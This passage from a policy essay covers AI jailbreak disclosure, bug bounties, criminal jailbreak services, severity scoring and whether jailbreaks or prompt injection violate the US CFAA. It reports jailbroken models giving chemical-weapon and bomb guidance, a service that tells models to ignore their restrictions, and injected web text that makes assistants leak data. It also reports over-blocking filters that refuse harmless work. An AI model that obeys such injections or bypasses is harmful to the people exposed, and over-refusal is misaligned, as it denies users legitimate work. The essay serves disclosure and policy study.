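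OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched it in March for problems such as hidden text that hijacks someone else's AI agent. The company says it may still reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and that it can fix with a discrete step. It will not pay for making a model rude or for extracting information that anyone can find with a search engine. This limit is sensible, because otherwise the company would have to review many trivial reports. But the exclusion also means that a serious jailbreak outside biology may have to wait for one of OpenAI's occasional private campaigns.

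*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's programme had rewarded only six findings when the post appeared, and that the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. The post says the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but adds that few researchers may know about the programme or that OpenAI may be trying to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

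### Google's reason, and an unanswered report

Google, Meta and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, leave jailbreaks out of their bounty programmes. SpaceXSI was formerly xAI and then SpaceXAI. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported the latest name change in October. SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security* page directs people reporting security flaws to HackerOne, while an earlier xAI contact file gives a separate email address for jailbreaks.

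Google has given several reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounties. Its criteria (Google, 2023) ruled out jailbreaks in a user's "own session" and pointed to a separate channel for reporting bad content. Piao and colleagues found that Google also argued a full fix might be "completely infeasible". In October 2025, the company launched a new bounty for its AI products that again excluded jailbreaks, while offering up to $20,000 for attacks on other people's accounts and data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google's view that a bounty isn't the right format for content problems. Google wants users to report those inside the product, with details of the model and the context.

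The point about a user's own session works for an insulting poem that only the user has to read, but it is weak for instructions that could hurt other people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave focus on Google's argument that repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be right, since a company can block one class quickly and still have no way to block them all. If so, Google has good reason to collect reports, even if it prefers not to pay for them.

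Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting tools in Google's products. They could give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not follow what happened next. They could also fill in a form for unlawful content, with no promise of action. Both tools collect complaints about a particular answer but had no place to describe the technique that produced it. An engineer would need that description to stop the technique from working on the next question.

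In their most troubling example, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak in October 2025 to the safety address of the company now called SpaceXSI. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, and the company may have fixed the problem without telling him. Even so, a researcher who hears nothing cannot know whether to test again, warn other companies or go to the authorities.

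Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence. A company that records a danger creates evidence that a plaintiff could later use to show negligence, so it might prefer not to acknowledge the report. They support this with a warning from legal scholars and with OpenAI's initial backing for a bill to limit liability for mass harm. This evidence shows that companies care about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak because of it. Reports would also go unanswered if a company had too few staff to handle them.

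They overstate the evidence when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to disclose a weapons jailbreak safely. Under its public bounty rules dated May 2026, Anthropic doesn't reward jailbreaks but asks people to email them to a dedicated address. A year earlier, it had begun accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people found on public forums, if the jailbreaks exposed information about biological threats. It would be fairer to say that nobody guarantees a reply. Gleave's contacts at the companies don't solve that problem. He and Barton-Cooper say that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetable for repairs.

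### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a remedy in two stages, the first of which individual companies could start at once. A non-disclosure agreement should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but leave researchers free to alert governments and other affected companies, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Companies should publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and ideally let researchers appeal to such an expert. Companies should also accept reports all year, on cyber as well as biological and chemical dangers, and regularly share jailbreak data with one another.

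In the second stage, an independent organisation would take over much of this work. It would check who submitted each report, grade the findings by a common standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the companies, and release figures on how long each company took to fix its models. The precedent is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws in a similar way since 1988, and no single software company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely once the center knows about it.

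The comparison with software is encouraging but incomplete. A clearing house for jailbreaks would hold working ways to get weapons advice from several models, so a leak could do more damage than a leak from any one company. It would also depend on money from the companies it embarrassed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly address the risk of a leak by having the organisation vet everyone who submits a report, but its own staff and computers would still be targets.

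A small part of this system already exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released as a demonstration in July 2026. The study behind it, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form at MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53. The researchers also consulted 49 experts, nine of whom worked for AI developers. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. To fix a problem with Claude, for example, Anthropic needs to know the version and whether the user reached it through the website, a programming interface or another company's product.

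FLARE-AI deals with this by requiring only six answers and showing further questions, up to 30 in all, when they are relevant. It then produces a report in a standard format and suggests which companies and databases should receive it. According to Carnegie Mellon University, if the report goes to the CERT Coordination Center, experts there review it and arrange disclosure with the affected companies when they think it is warranted.

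The tool saves researchers from filling in the same form a dozen times, but it can't make a company read the report. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) acknowledges that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly at launch, so researchers may still have to download a report and send it themselves.

Someone who mainly wants to be paid can also report to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in many companies' models. Its *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic pay the few people they admit to their own programmes.

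### When a public jailbreak counts as research

Longpre and colleagues borrow a definition of good faith from the US Department of Justice, under which a tester tries to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to improve security or safety. A jailbreak doesn't become research just because the tester calls it that or works at a university. Outsiders can't see the tester's motive, but they can check what the tester did.

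Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot as safety research should be able to state a question that the jailbreak could answer. Mark Riedl's basketball forecast passes this test, though only just, because it could have exposed bias. Willison's game of persuading ChatGPT to suggest crimes doesn't pass unless the player wants to learn more than whether it can be done. A jailbreak done for fun can still qualify, since a player can learn a good deal from a game.

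Researchers should also record a jailbreak in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. A single screenshot is weak evidence because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and companies change their models without much notice. The record needs the model version, the date, the full exchange and the number of successes and failures. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires attacks that hijack an agent to succeed at least half the time, but *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that a terrorist needs to succeed only once. A researcher can address both concerns by reporting the success rate accurately, even if it is one in fifty.

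The hardest condition for a researcher to meet is to elicit no more than necessary. In its bounty rules, Anthropic asks people who find ordinary security flaws to do only what is needed to prove the flaw exists. With a jailbreak, the proof of a serious failure may be the dangerous text itself, and a developer may dismiss a report that leaves it out. The private programmes reduce this problem by setting the questions in advance, so researchers don't have to invent worse ones to be convincing. For someone working alone, redaction like Barton-Cooper's is a reasonable substitute. Some material is off limits whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues warn that in some places knowingly generating certain images can be a crime, even as a test, and FLARE-AI sends anyone with child sexual abuse material to the authorities instead of accepting it.

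Finally, the finding has to reach someone who can fix the problem. Posting a working prompt on social media may do that, but it also reaches everyone else at once. This hardly matters if the prompt makes a shop's chatbot talk like a pirate, but a researcher who finds a universal jailbreak that unlocks weapons advice should report it privately first and give the company time to act. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks for the same order and supports the researcher's right to publish later. A researcher who has no contacts at the company, or whose email goes unanswered, can at least send a report to the CERT Coordination Center and keep a dated copy.

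## The case that jailbreaking is misuse

Developers and security officials who call jailbreaking misuse usually begin by pointing out that a jailbreak prompt posted online works for anyone who copies it. The author may have posted it as a joke or to get the flaw fixed, but a reader who wants help writing malware gets the same bypass. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more outside testing, think posting a powerful jailbreak openly is unsafe, because other people could use it to extract dangerous information before the company fixes the model.

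The harm also falls on people other than the jailbreaker. Someone who jailbreaks a phone mostly risks their own phone, but if a jailbroken chatbot helps someone make a bomb, the victims never agreed to the risk and may never have used a chatbot. The company also responds to a bypass with stricter filters, which block some harmless requests from other customers.

A sincere protester who publishes a working jailbreak that produces weapons advice creates the same danger as a malicious one, so this argument applies whatever the jailbreaker's motives. It depends on whether jailbreaks let people do harm they couldn't otherwise have done, and whether those people benefit from what hobbyists and researchers publish.

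### Armed groups and paid services

The most alarming evidence comes from 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said that both main factions had set up special units to use chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described training sessions between 2023 and 2025 where foreign operatives handed out laptops and explained how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. When a chatbot refused a request, trained members worked around the refusal, asked their trainers for help or switched accounts. One man said that the group had learned from AI which chemicals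 would make its bombs more powerful.

These are recollections, and Juelich did not measure how much the chatbots helped or claim that any attack would have been impossible without them. She also didn't test whether the same methods would defeat the latest safeguards. Some of the group's questions may not have needed a jailbreak. ADF Magazine reports that commanders asked AI how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around military bases, and a chatbot might well have explained such a jump to someone who didn't mention the bases. The fighters learned to jailbreak from visiting trainers, and it is unclear whether the trainers had learned from public posts.

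*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a warning that claims in this field often rest on "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". Juelich's interviews are stronger evidence than that. They also fit CSIS's forecast that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, since the former members described stronger explosives and better-coordinated small units, not a new kind of attack.

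Criminals can also buy a jailbreak as part of a subscription. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported on August 19 that ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, had investigated a website called Kriminal. The site charges $12.99 to $99 a month for a chatbot with "no guardrails". Its features include dossiers on individuals and a mode for writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. On a cybercrime network, its sellers denied that the chatbot was someone else's model with a jailbreak.

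ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* contradicts them. The researchers found the site's suppliers named in the code it sends to visitors' browsers. Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI (then called SpaceXAI), was the main model for every chat, and other companies' models handled special tasks. The sellers had added a payment system and instructions telling the models to ignore their restrictions.

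The code is good evidence that Kriminal rents its models. The evidence for the jailbreak is weaker, because the researchers got the instructions by asking the chatbot. They concede that operators can build such a service to give any answer they like. Kriminal's claim of more than 2,300 active users is advertising, and ThreatDown does not connect the site to any particular crime. But the sellers are selling the bypass, so a buyer doesn't need to know how to jailbreak a model.

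Other security firms describe a similar trade. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that by the end of 2025 the criminal market was consolidating around lasting services that jailbreak commercial models, though sellers repeatedly claimed to have their own. Cato Networks (2026) followed one seller who, within three months, went from posting a jailbreak tutorial to running a platform that scans websites for weaknesses. These firms sell protection against the threats they describe, and they can exaggerate. Cato calls the significance of a leaked Fable 5 system prompt "enormous", although Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't consider their disclosure a security risk.

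Developers have evidence of misuse from their own records. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), an article by Anthropic staff, describes a spying campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations. It also says that criminal groups and politically motivated hackers now run similar campaigns. This shows that attackers want help from these tools, but misuse is broader than jailbreaking, and some attackers may get what they need by asking for tasks that look innocent.

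Many criminals can avoid commercial chatbots. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose publishers advertise them as uncensored or something similar. People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, plenty of them presumably for lawful reasons. But when a criminal runs one of these models on their own computer, no company can read the prompts or close an account. Anyone who blames a crime on a jailbreak therefore has to ask whether one of these models would have given the same help.

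### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, begins with that comparison. It covers only jailbreaks that help with attacks on computers. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Help that scanners or weaker models already provide | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
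| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | A technique that is already public |

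The assessor adds the scores and places the total in one of five bands: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may then raise the rating, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

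Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while one that produces an SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic's most useful example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would rate as severe. Getting a present-day model to find the same flaw would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it and the capability gain is zero. The ratings differ even though the model's output is essentially the same in both cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier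 AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice.

The scale supports the misuse argument on one important point, which is that publishing a dangerous jailbreak can move it into a higher band. The jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum once it is public. But a jailbreak that provides no gain stays at CJS-0 no matter how many people see it.

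As freely available models get better at attacking computers, each new jailbreak adds less to what criminals already have, so it scores lower against that baseline. The ratings could therefore improve while the total damage grows.

Anthropic, itself a developer, wrote the scale just after it had lost the use of its best models because of a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Such a jailbreak ranks low on a scale that starts with capability gain, which is reasonable but also suited the company.

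Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and asked for criticism. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, whose author helped found a rival scoring project, compares the arrangement to software vendors rating their own vulnerabilities. It also objects that the scale's four axes leave out where the model is deployed. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

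Other rating systems use different criteria. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of its score on the share of tested vendors and models that a technique works on, and the rest on the technique's flexibility across subjects and the danger of its output. Because 0DIN adds these together, a technique earns points for working widely even if its output isn't very dangerous. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. That would give the industry a common standard but not an independent one, since the forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

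FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up. Less than a week later, however, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so a model that holds up in one test can still fail in another.

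### Rude words and search results

Much public jailbreaking yields only rude language or easily searched information. OpenAI excludes both from its Safety Bug Bounty, and output that the developer won't pay to learn about is hard to call a danger to the public. Stevens recalls in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that many early prompts in circulation often didn't work. As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

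However, OpenAI's rule covers only what it will reward, and its biology programme does pay for universal jailbreaks. The same technique can also produce both harmless and dangerous output. A player who uses it to get a dirty joke may have found a prompt that would give someone else instructions for a weapon, and may never learn this because they never ask for such instructions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave provide some evidence that publication helps attackers. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. This is better evidence than anything in the Boko Haram interviews, because the researchers started from public material. It also means that a hobbyist can't judge a technique only by what it produced the first time, though it's hard to blame any one person for posting the techniques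 when they were already public.

### What stricter filters cost

Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The company admitted that the filter would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A programmer who had never tried to jailbreak anything would then get an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

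Anthropic had already set its filters to block requests that were probably harmless, a precaution it calls a safety margin. This restricts security professionals the most. Fable 5's filters are meant to block penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's system with permission, until Anthropic has a better way to identify trustworthy users. Resilient Cyber's article reports that asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks triggered a filter.

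How often the filters intervene depends on the subject. Tech Jack Solutions reports that, by Anthropic's early figure, the filters sent fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions to another model. In a small test in June, an author writing as seconds0 found that the filters blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions. The two results are compatible because most sessions don't involve the sensitive subjects.

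Biologists were the worst affected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. In August it narrowed the filter. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

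Jailbreakers are only partly to blame for over-blocking. Anthropic imposed the biology restrictions before launch because it feared misuse and needed more time to make the filter precise. The coding restrictions did follow a bypass, but Amazon's researchers had written a report rather than posted a prompt for the public. A private report leads to the same stricter filter as a public post if the company fixes the flaw in the same way. Critics who count over-blocking against jailbreaking must therefore also count it against the safety research they welcome, or argue that the research justifies it. That justification is good for research into serious flaws but weak for stunts that teach nobody anything and make the filter worse for everyone.

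### Is it vandalism?

Vandalism is a narrower charge than misuse, because a vandal damages something that other people own or use. Defacing a website changes what every visitor sees until the owner repairs it, whereas making a chatbot swear in a private conversation normally doesn't change the assistant the next customer gets. By this test, the culture jammers were closer to vandalism than most jailbreakers are. The Billboard Liberation Front altered a sign that belonged to someone else, and the Barbie Liberation Organization put altered dolls back on the shelf for strangers to buy.

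Publishing the conversation doesn't change this. DPD switched off the AI part of its chat service after Ashley Beauchamp posted a poem the chatbot had written. Other customers lost the AI chat, but DPD made that decision about its own product, just as a restaurant might change its menu after a bad review.

The charge of misuse is fair when a user alters something shared. If an assistant remembers what one person tells it and uses that with everyone else, someone who teaches it abuse has damaged it for the others. Prompt injection through text planted on a web page may do worse, because it can harm everyone whose assistant reads the page. Flooding a service with automated prompts until other customers can't use it, usually called denial of service, is also damage, regardless of what the prompts contain. Anthropic puts denial of service and defacement in the same category of destructive attacks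 that Fable 5 should never assist.

A company's bot that replies to the public on social media is a harder case. If a user tricks it into posting an insult, the insult stays on the company's page, under the company's name, until somebody deletes it. This is fairly close to graffiti, even though the user has changed no code and broken no filter for anyone else. A protest would also reach the most people in this setting.

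## Whether a prompt can be unlawful access to a computer

A jailbreak can harm people without being hacking in the legal sense, but companies don't always make that distinction. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, saying the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT by using "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use. OpenAI was defending itself against a copyright claim, not suing for hacking, but *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) cites the accusation as a sign that AI companies may treat carefully worded prompts as hacking.

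In the United States, a claim that a prompt was unlawful access would normally rest on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed the Act in 1984, mainly to deal with computer trespass, and has widened it considerably since. Both prosecutors and companies can bring cases under it, so how a court interprets the Act in a company's civil suit against a customer also affects who can go to prison.

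### What the CFAA requires

Section 1030(a)(2)(C) is the most important provision for jailbreaks. It applies to a person who deliberately uses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and gets information from a protected computer as a result.

The Act doesn't define access, but a user who sends a message to a chatbot's servers and gets a reply has very probably accessed them. The servers are protected computers, because courts apply that term to practically anything connected to the internet.

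A person acts without authorisation if they have no permission to use the computer at all, and exceeds their authorisation if they use permitted access to obtain or alter information "in the computer" that they aren't entitled to obtain or alter. Anyone may open a ChatGPT account, so arguments about jailbreaks mostly concern whether a permitted user exceeded their authorisation.

The requirement that a person obtained information is easy to meet. Seeing the information is probably enough, without copying it or taking it away. A chatbot's answer raises an unusual problem, though, because if the model composes it on request, it was not in the computer before the user asked.

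To meet the intent requirement, the person must have meant to gain the access, but needn't have meant any harm. Albert and colleagues conclude that a well-meaning researcher would still be liable if the access was unauthorised.

Section 1030(a)(5) sets out separate offences for damaging computers. One punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer. It applies even to people with permission to use the computer. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Courts have found damage where a trade union flooded a company's phones and email, but generally not where someone only saw confidential information. A jailbreak that affects only one conversation therefore does no damage in this sense, but a prompt that corrupts what other customers receive, or stops the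 service, might.

In *Pulte Homes*, the union case, the court let the damage claim go ahead but dismissed the claims that depended on access without authorisation, because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked permission to email it. A chatbot open to the public is similar to an inbox because its operator has invited strangers to send it text.

A company that sues must usually show a loss of at least $5,000. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost when a service goes down. The Supreme Court has said that both damage and loss concern technological harms, such as corrupted files. This makes it doubtful that a company could count embarrassment over a screenshot of an offensive reply, or the salaries of staff who worked on making the model's replies less offensive. Prosecutors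 do not need to prove a $5,000 loss for the basic offence of obtaining information, though the offence can become a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000.

### Van Buren and the gates

The leading case on authorisation, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), concerned Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia who was allowed to use a police database for his work. He searched it for a licence plate because someone had offered him money for the information. The offer was part of an FBI sting, and a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access.

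Federal appeals courts disagreed about such cases. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) counted four circuits that treated access for an improper purpose as a violation, which could make breaching a website's terms a crime. Three others, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, found a violation only if the person got around a technical barrier. The paper correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow interpretation.

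The Court adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area within it. Van Buren could look up licence plates, so the gate was up, and his corrupt reason for doing so didn't change that. He would have exceeded his access if he had obtained information from files, folders or databases that were off limits to him.

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical limits can close off part of a computer or whether a contract or policy can too. A company could therefore still argue that its terms put certain answers off limits. But a ban on asking for dangerous material looks much like the rule that Van Buren broke, since both restrict what a person may do with a system they are allowed to use.

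A technical safeguard gives the company a better argument, but the opinion is unclear about that too. Albert and colleagues find two lines of reasoning in it. In some passages, exceeding access means entering an area where one has no right to be. A jailbreaker who types into the ordinary chat box hasn't done that, and is more like a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages refer only to obtaining information located in off-limits areas. On that wording, a jailbreaker who obtained such information might exceed access without entering the area.

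Both versions depend on dividing a chatbot into areas, which is harder than dividing a filing system. The input box, the system prompt and the model could count as three areas, but they could also count as one, because the software gives the model the system prompt and the user's message as a single run of text. Albert and colleagues suggest that treating the whole model as one database would widen liability. It seems at least as likely to narrow it, because a user who is allowed into the only area cannot enter a forbidden one.

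### A real barrier or a speed bump

The broadest reading of the Act comes from Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), he argues that a user who deliberately gets around a content restriction has accessed a computer without authorisation. He reasons that every generative AI system has code that determines what content it may produce, and that this code is a gate like any other. He adds that it makes little difference whether the forbidden information was already in a database or the model generated it.

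Kilovaty's main comparison for prompt injection, a term he also uses for jailbreaks, is SQL injection, the web-form attack it is named after. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, considers SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal". Kilovaty thinks prompt injection deserves the same treatment because both make a system do something its code normally prevents.

The comparison with SQL injection is weaker than it looks. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article in the Cornell Policy Review, reports that Kerr objects to SQL injection partly because it is contrary to the intended function of the web browser. Companies design chatbots to follow instructions in plain English, whereas a name field is not meant to run commands. SQL injection also typically exposes or alters existing records, often other people's, while a reworded request usually produces new text. Kilovaty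 describes the restrictions as "hard-coded", which fits a separate filter much better than a model's trained tendency to refuse.

Albert and colleagues think there is a reasonable case that prompt injection violates the CFAA, even when a researcher does it in good faith, but that *Van Buren* leaves room for narrower readings. They are most confident about liability for someone who has no permission to use the system at all. They call liability plausible but not definitive for the ordinary user of a public chatbot, because it depends on which areas and gates a court recognizes in the model.

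All three had also worked on the 2020 paper, which found less legal risk in a related kind of attack. It concluded that people who fool an image classifier or an antivirus program with a misleading input are unlikely to be liable, because they get past no barrier and only trick the system into a wrong response. Those classifiers weren't designed to withhold anything from the attacker, so the conclusion doesn't automatically apply to chatbots. But the reasoning helps a jailbreaker, who also sends an ordinary query and gets a response the company didn't want.

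Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford are the most sceptical. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they conclude that the CFAA offers AI companies "limited recourse" against people who break their terms. They also doubt that the companies own much of what they are trying to control, since the model's output probably belongs to nobody. For a jailbreak, the sceptical argument is that it is a stretch to call rephrasing a question hacking, because the user has asked for text through the channel the owner provided and received it.

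Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump" shows where these readings differ. In his view, getting past code is a crime only if the code was a real barrier. Kilovaty acknowledges that this is hard to apply to AI, and asks how good a safeguard would have to be. If the test is strength, some safeguards may count as real barriers, such as the one that stopped nearly everyone in Anthropic's public challenge. A refusal that a user can get around by slightly rewording the question is at most a speed bump.

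However, a safeguard's strength may be the wrong measure. Even a bad password is a gate, because it separates people who may come in from people who may not. Most chatbot safeguards don't do this. They limit what the chatbot will answer based on what a user has typed, no matter who the user is.

That could change if companies start to give different users different answers. If Anthropic, for example, let only specialists whose identity it had checked use Fable 5 for penetration testing, someone who posed as a specialist would have passed a much more familiar kind of gate. The impersonation would strengthen the CFAA claim, even if the prompt itself were straightforward.

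Kilovaty himself wants prosecutors to concentrate on a limited set of dangerous jailbreaks, and *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) proposes ways to separate these from the rest. His earlier article suggested looking more at the person's state of mind and at what the model produced, such as malicious code. This is a sensible policy, but it is hard to find in the Act, whose test is whether the access was authorised and which doesn't distinguish malware from a dirty joke. A court that treated the model's refusal as a gate in the malware case would have trouble explaining why the same refusal was not a gate when the user wanted the joke.

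### Three acts compared

The table applies the elements to three acts. It assumes the user in the first two has a valid account and the attacker in the third has no right to see the victim's data.

| Element | Rewording a refused question | Extracting a system prompt | Planting text that makes another person's assistant leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By the user, through the chat box | By the user, through the chat box | Disputed, because the victim's assistant opens the data |
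| Authorisation | Exceeded only if a refusal is a gate | Exceeded if the hidden text is an off-limits area | The assistant has it, but the attacker does not |
| Information | A newly written answer | Existing text that the operator hides | Another person's private data |
| Intent | Usually clear | Usually clear | Clear for the planting, less so for the access |
| Damage | None | None | None from a leak alone |
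| $5,000 loss | Hard to show | Possible, if a court counts the response costs | Easier to show |

A subscriber might ask a chatbot for a scene in which a burglar picks a lock, get a refusal and reword the request until the chatbot writes the scene. The subscriber logged in with a valid password and received text that did not exist before the request. Kilovaty could point to the rewording as evidence of intent, particularly if the prompt included a string of symbols whose only purpose is to confuse the model. But this would prove only that the user wanted to get past the refusal, not that the refusal was a gate.

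A model's answers also vary, so the subscriber might get the scene just by sending the original request again. Under the Supreme Court's test, a person either can or cannot enter an area, and it is not obvious how to apply that when the same request from the same person is sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For all these reasons, rewording a refused question is probably not a crime under the CFAA, at least if the user only reads the result.

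A system prompt gives the company a stronger case, because it exists before the conversation starts and the user knows the operator has chosen to hide it. Extracting the prompt could count as exceeding access if that means obtaining information that is off limits, but probably not if it means entering a forbidden area, because the text was already in the model's context and the model repeated it in the same chat. Whether the operator keeps its prompts secret also matters. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, and a company that does this has little basis for complaining when someone gets the model to recite one.

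Albert and colleagues doubt that extracting the prompt could count as damage, since the system works as well afterwards as before. Whether the company could recover any money it spent investigating and changing the prompt depends on whether a court sees that work as repairing a technological harm or as improving the product.

The third act is the most harmful, but it is hard to fit under the CFAA. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a visitor's assistant reads them and sends the visitor's private messages to the attacker. The attacker never logged in to the visitor's account, and the assistant had permission to open both the page and the messages. Khanna argues that every gate was legitimately open, so on a strict reading of *Van Buren* nobody exceeded their access.

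Albert and colleagues see the same gap but suggest that a court could close it by treating the visitor and the assistant as mere tools through which the attacker gained access. They call a version of this argument novel and don't know whether a court would accept it. Older law offers some support. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points to *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program spread across university, government and military computers. He was liable even though the program spread without further direction from him. But Morris's program copied itself, whereas the planted text works only if an assistant reads it and follows it.

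The damage provision doesn't require the attacker to have accessed anything, but it does require damage, and a leak alone doesn't count. Khanna mentions planted instructions that told AI agents to delete backup directories. An attacker whose text did that would face much more legal risk than one who only caused a leak. A prosecutor would still have to show that a sentence in plain English is a "program, information, code, or command". It seems to be one on an ordinary reading, since it tells a computer what to do. But in a 2008 hearing about a talk on flaws in Boston's transit system, a federal judge suggested that all four words have a more technical meaning.

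Khanna proposes amending the Act so that exceeding access includes making an authorised system act outside what its user has approved. This would cover the planted text but not the subscriber who wanted a burglary scene, because the subscriber approved everything the assistant did. It would be better than interpreting the present wording broadly enough to cover both.

### What the courts have decided

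No American court appears to have ruled on whether a plain jailbreak violates the CFAA. The closest cases are those that OpenEvidence, which offers a medical chatbot, filed against three competitors in 2025.

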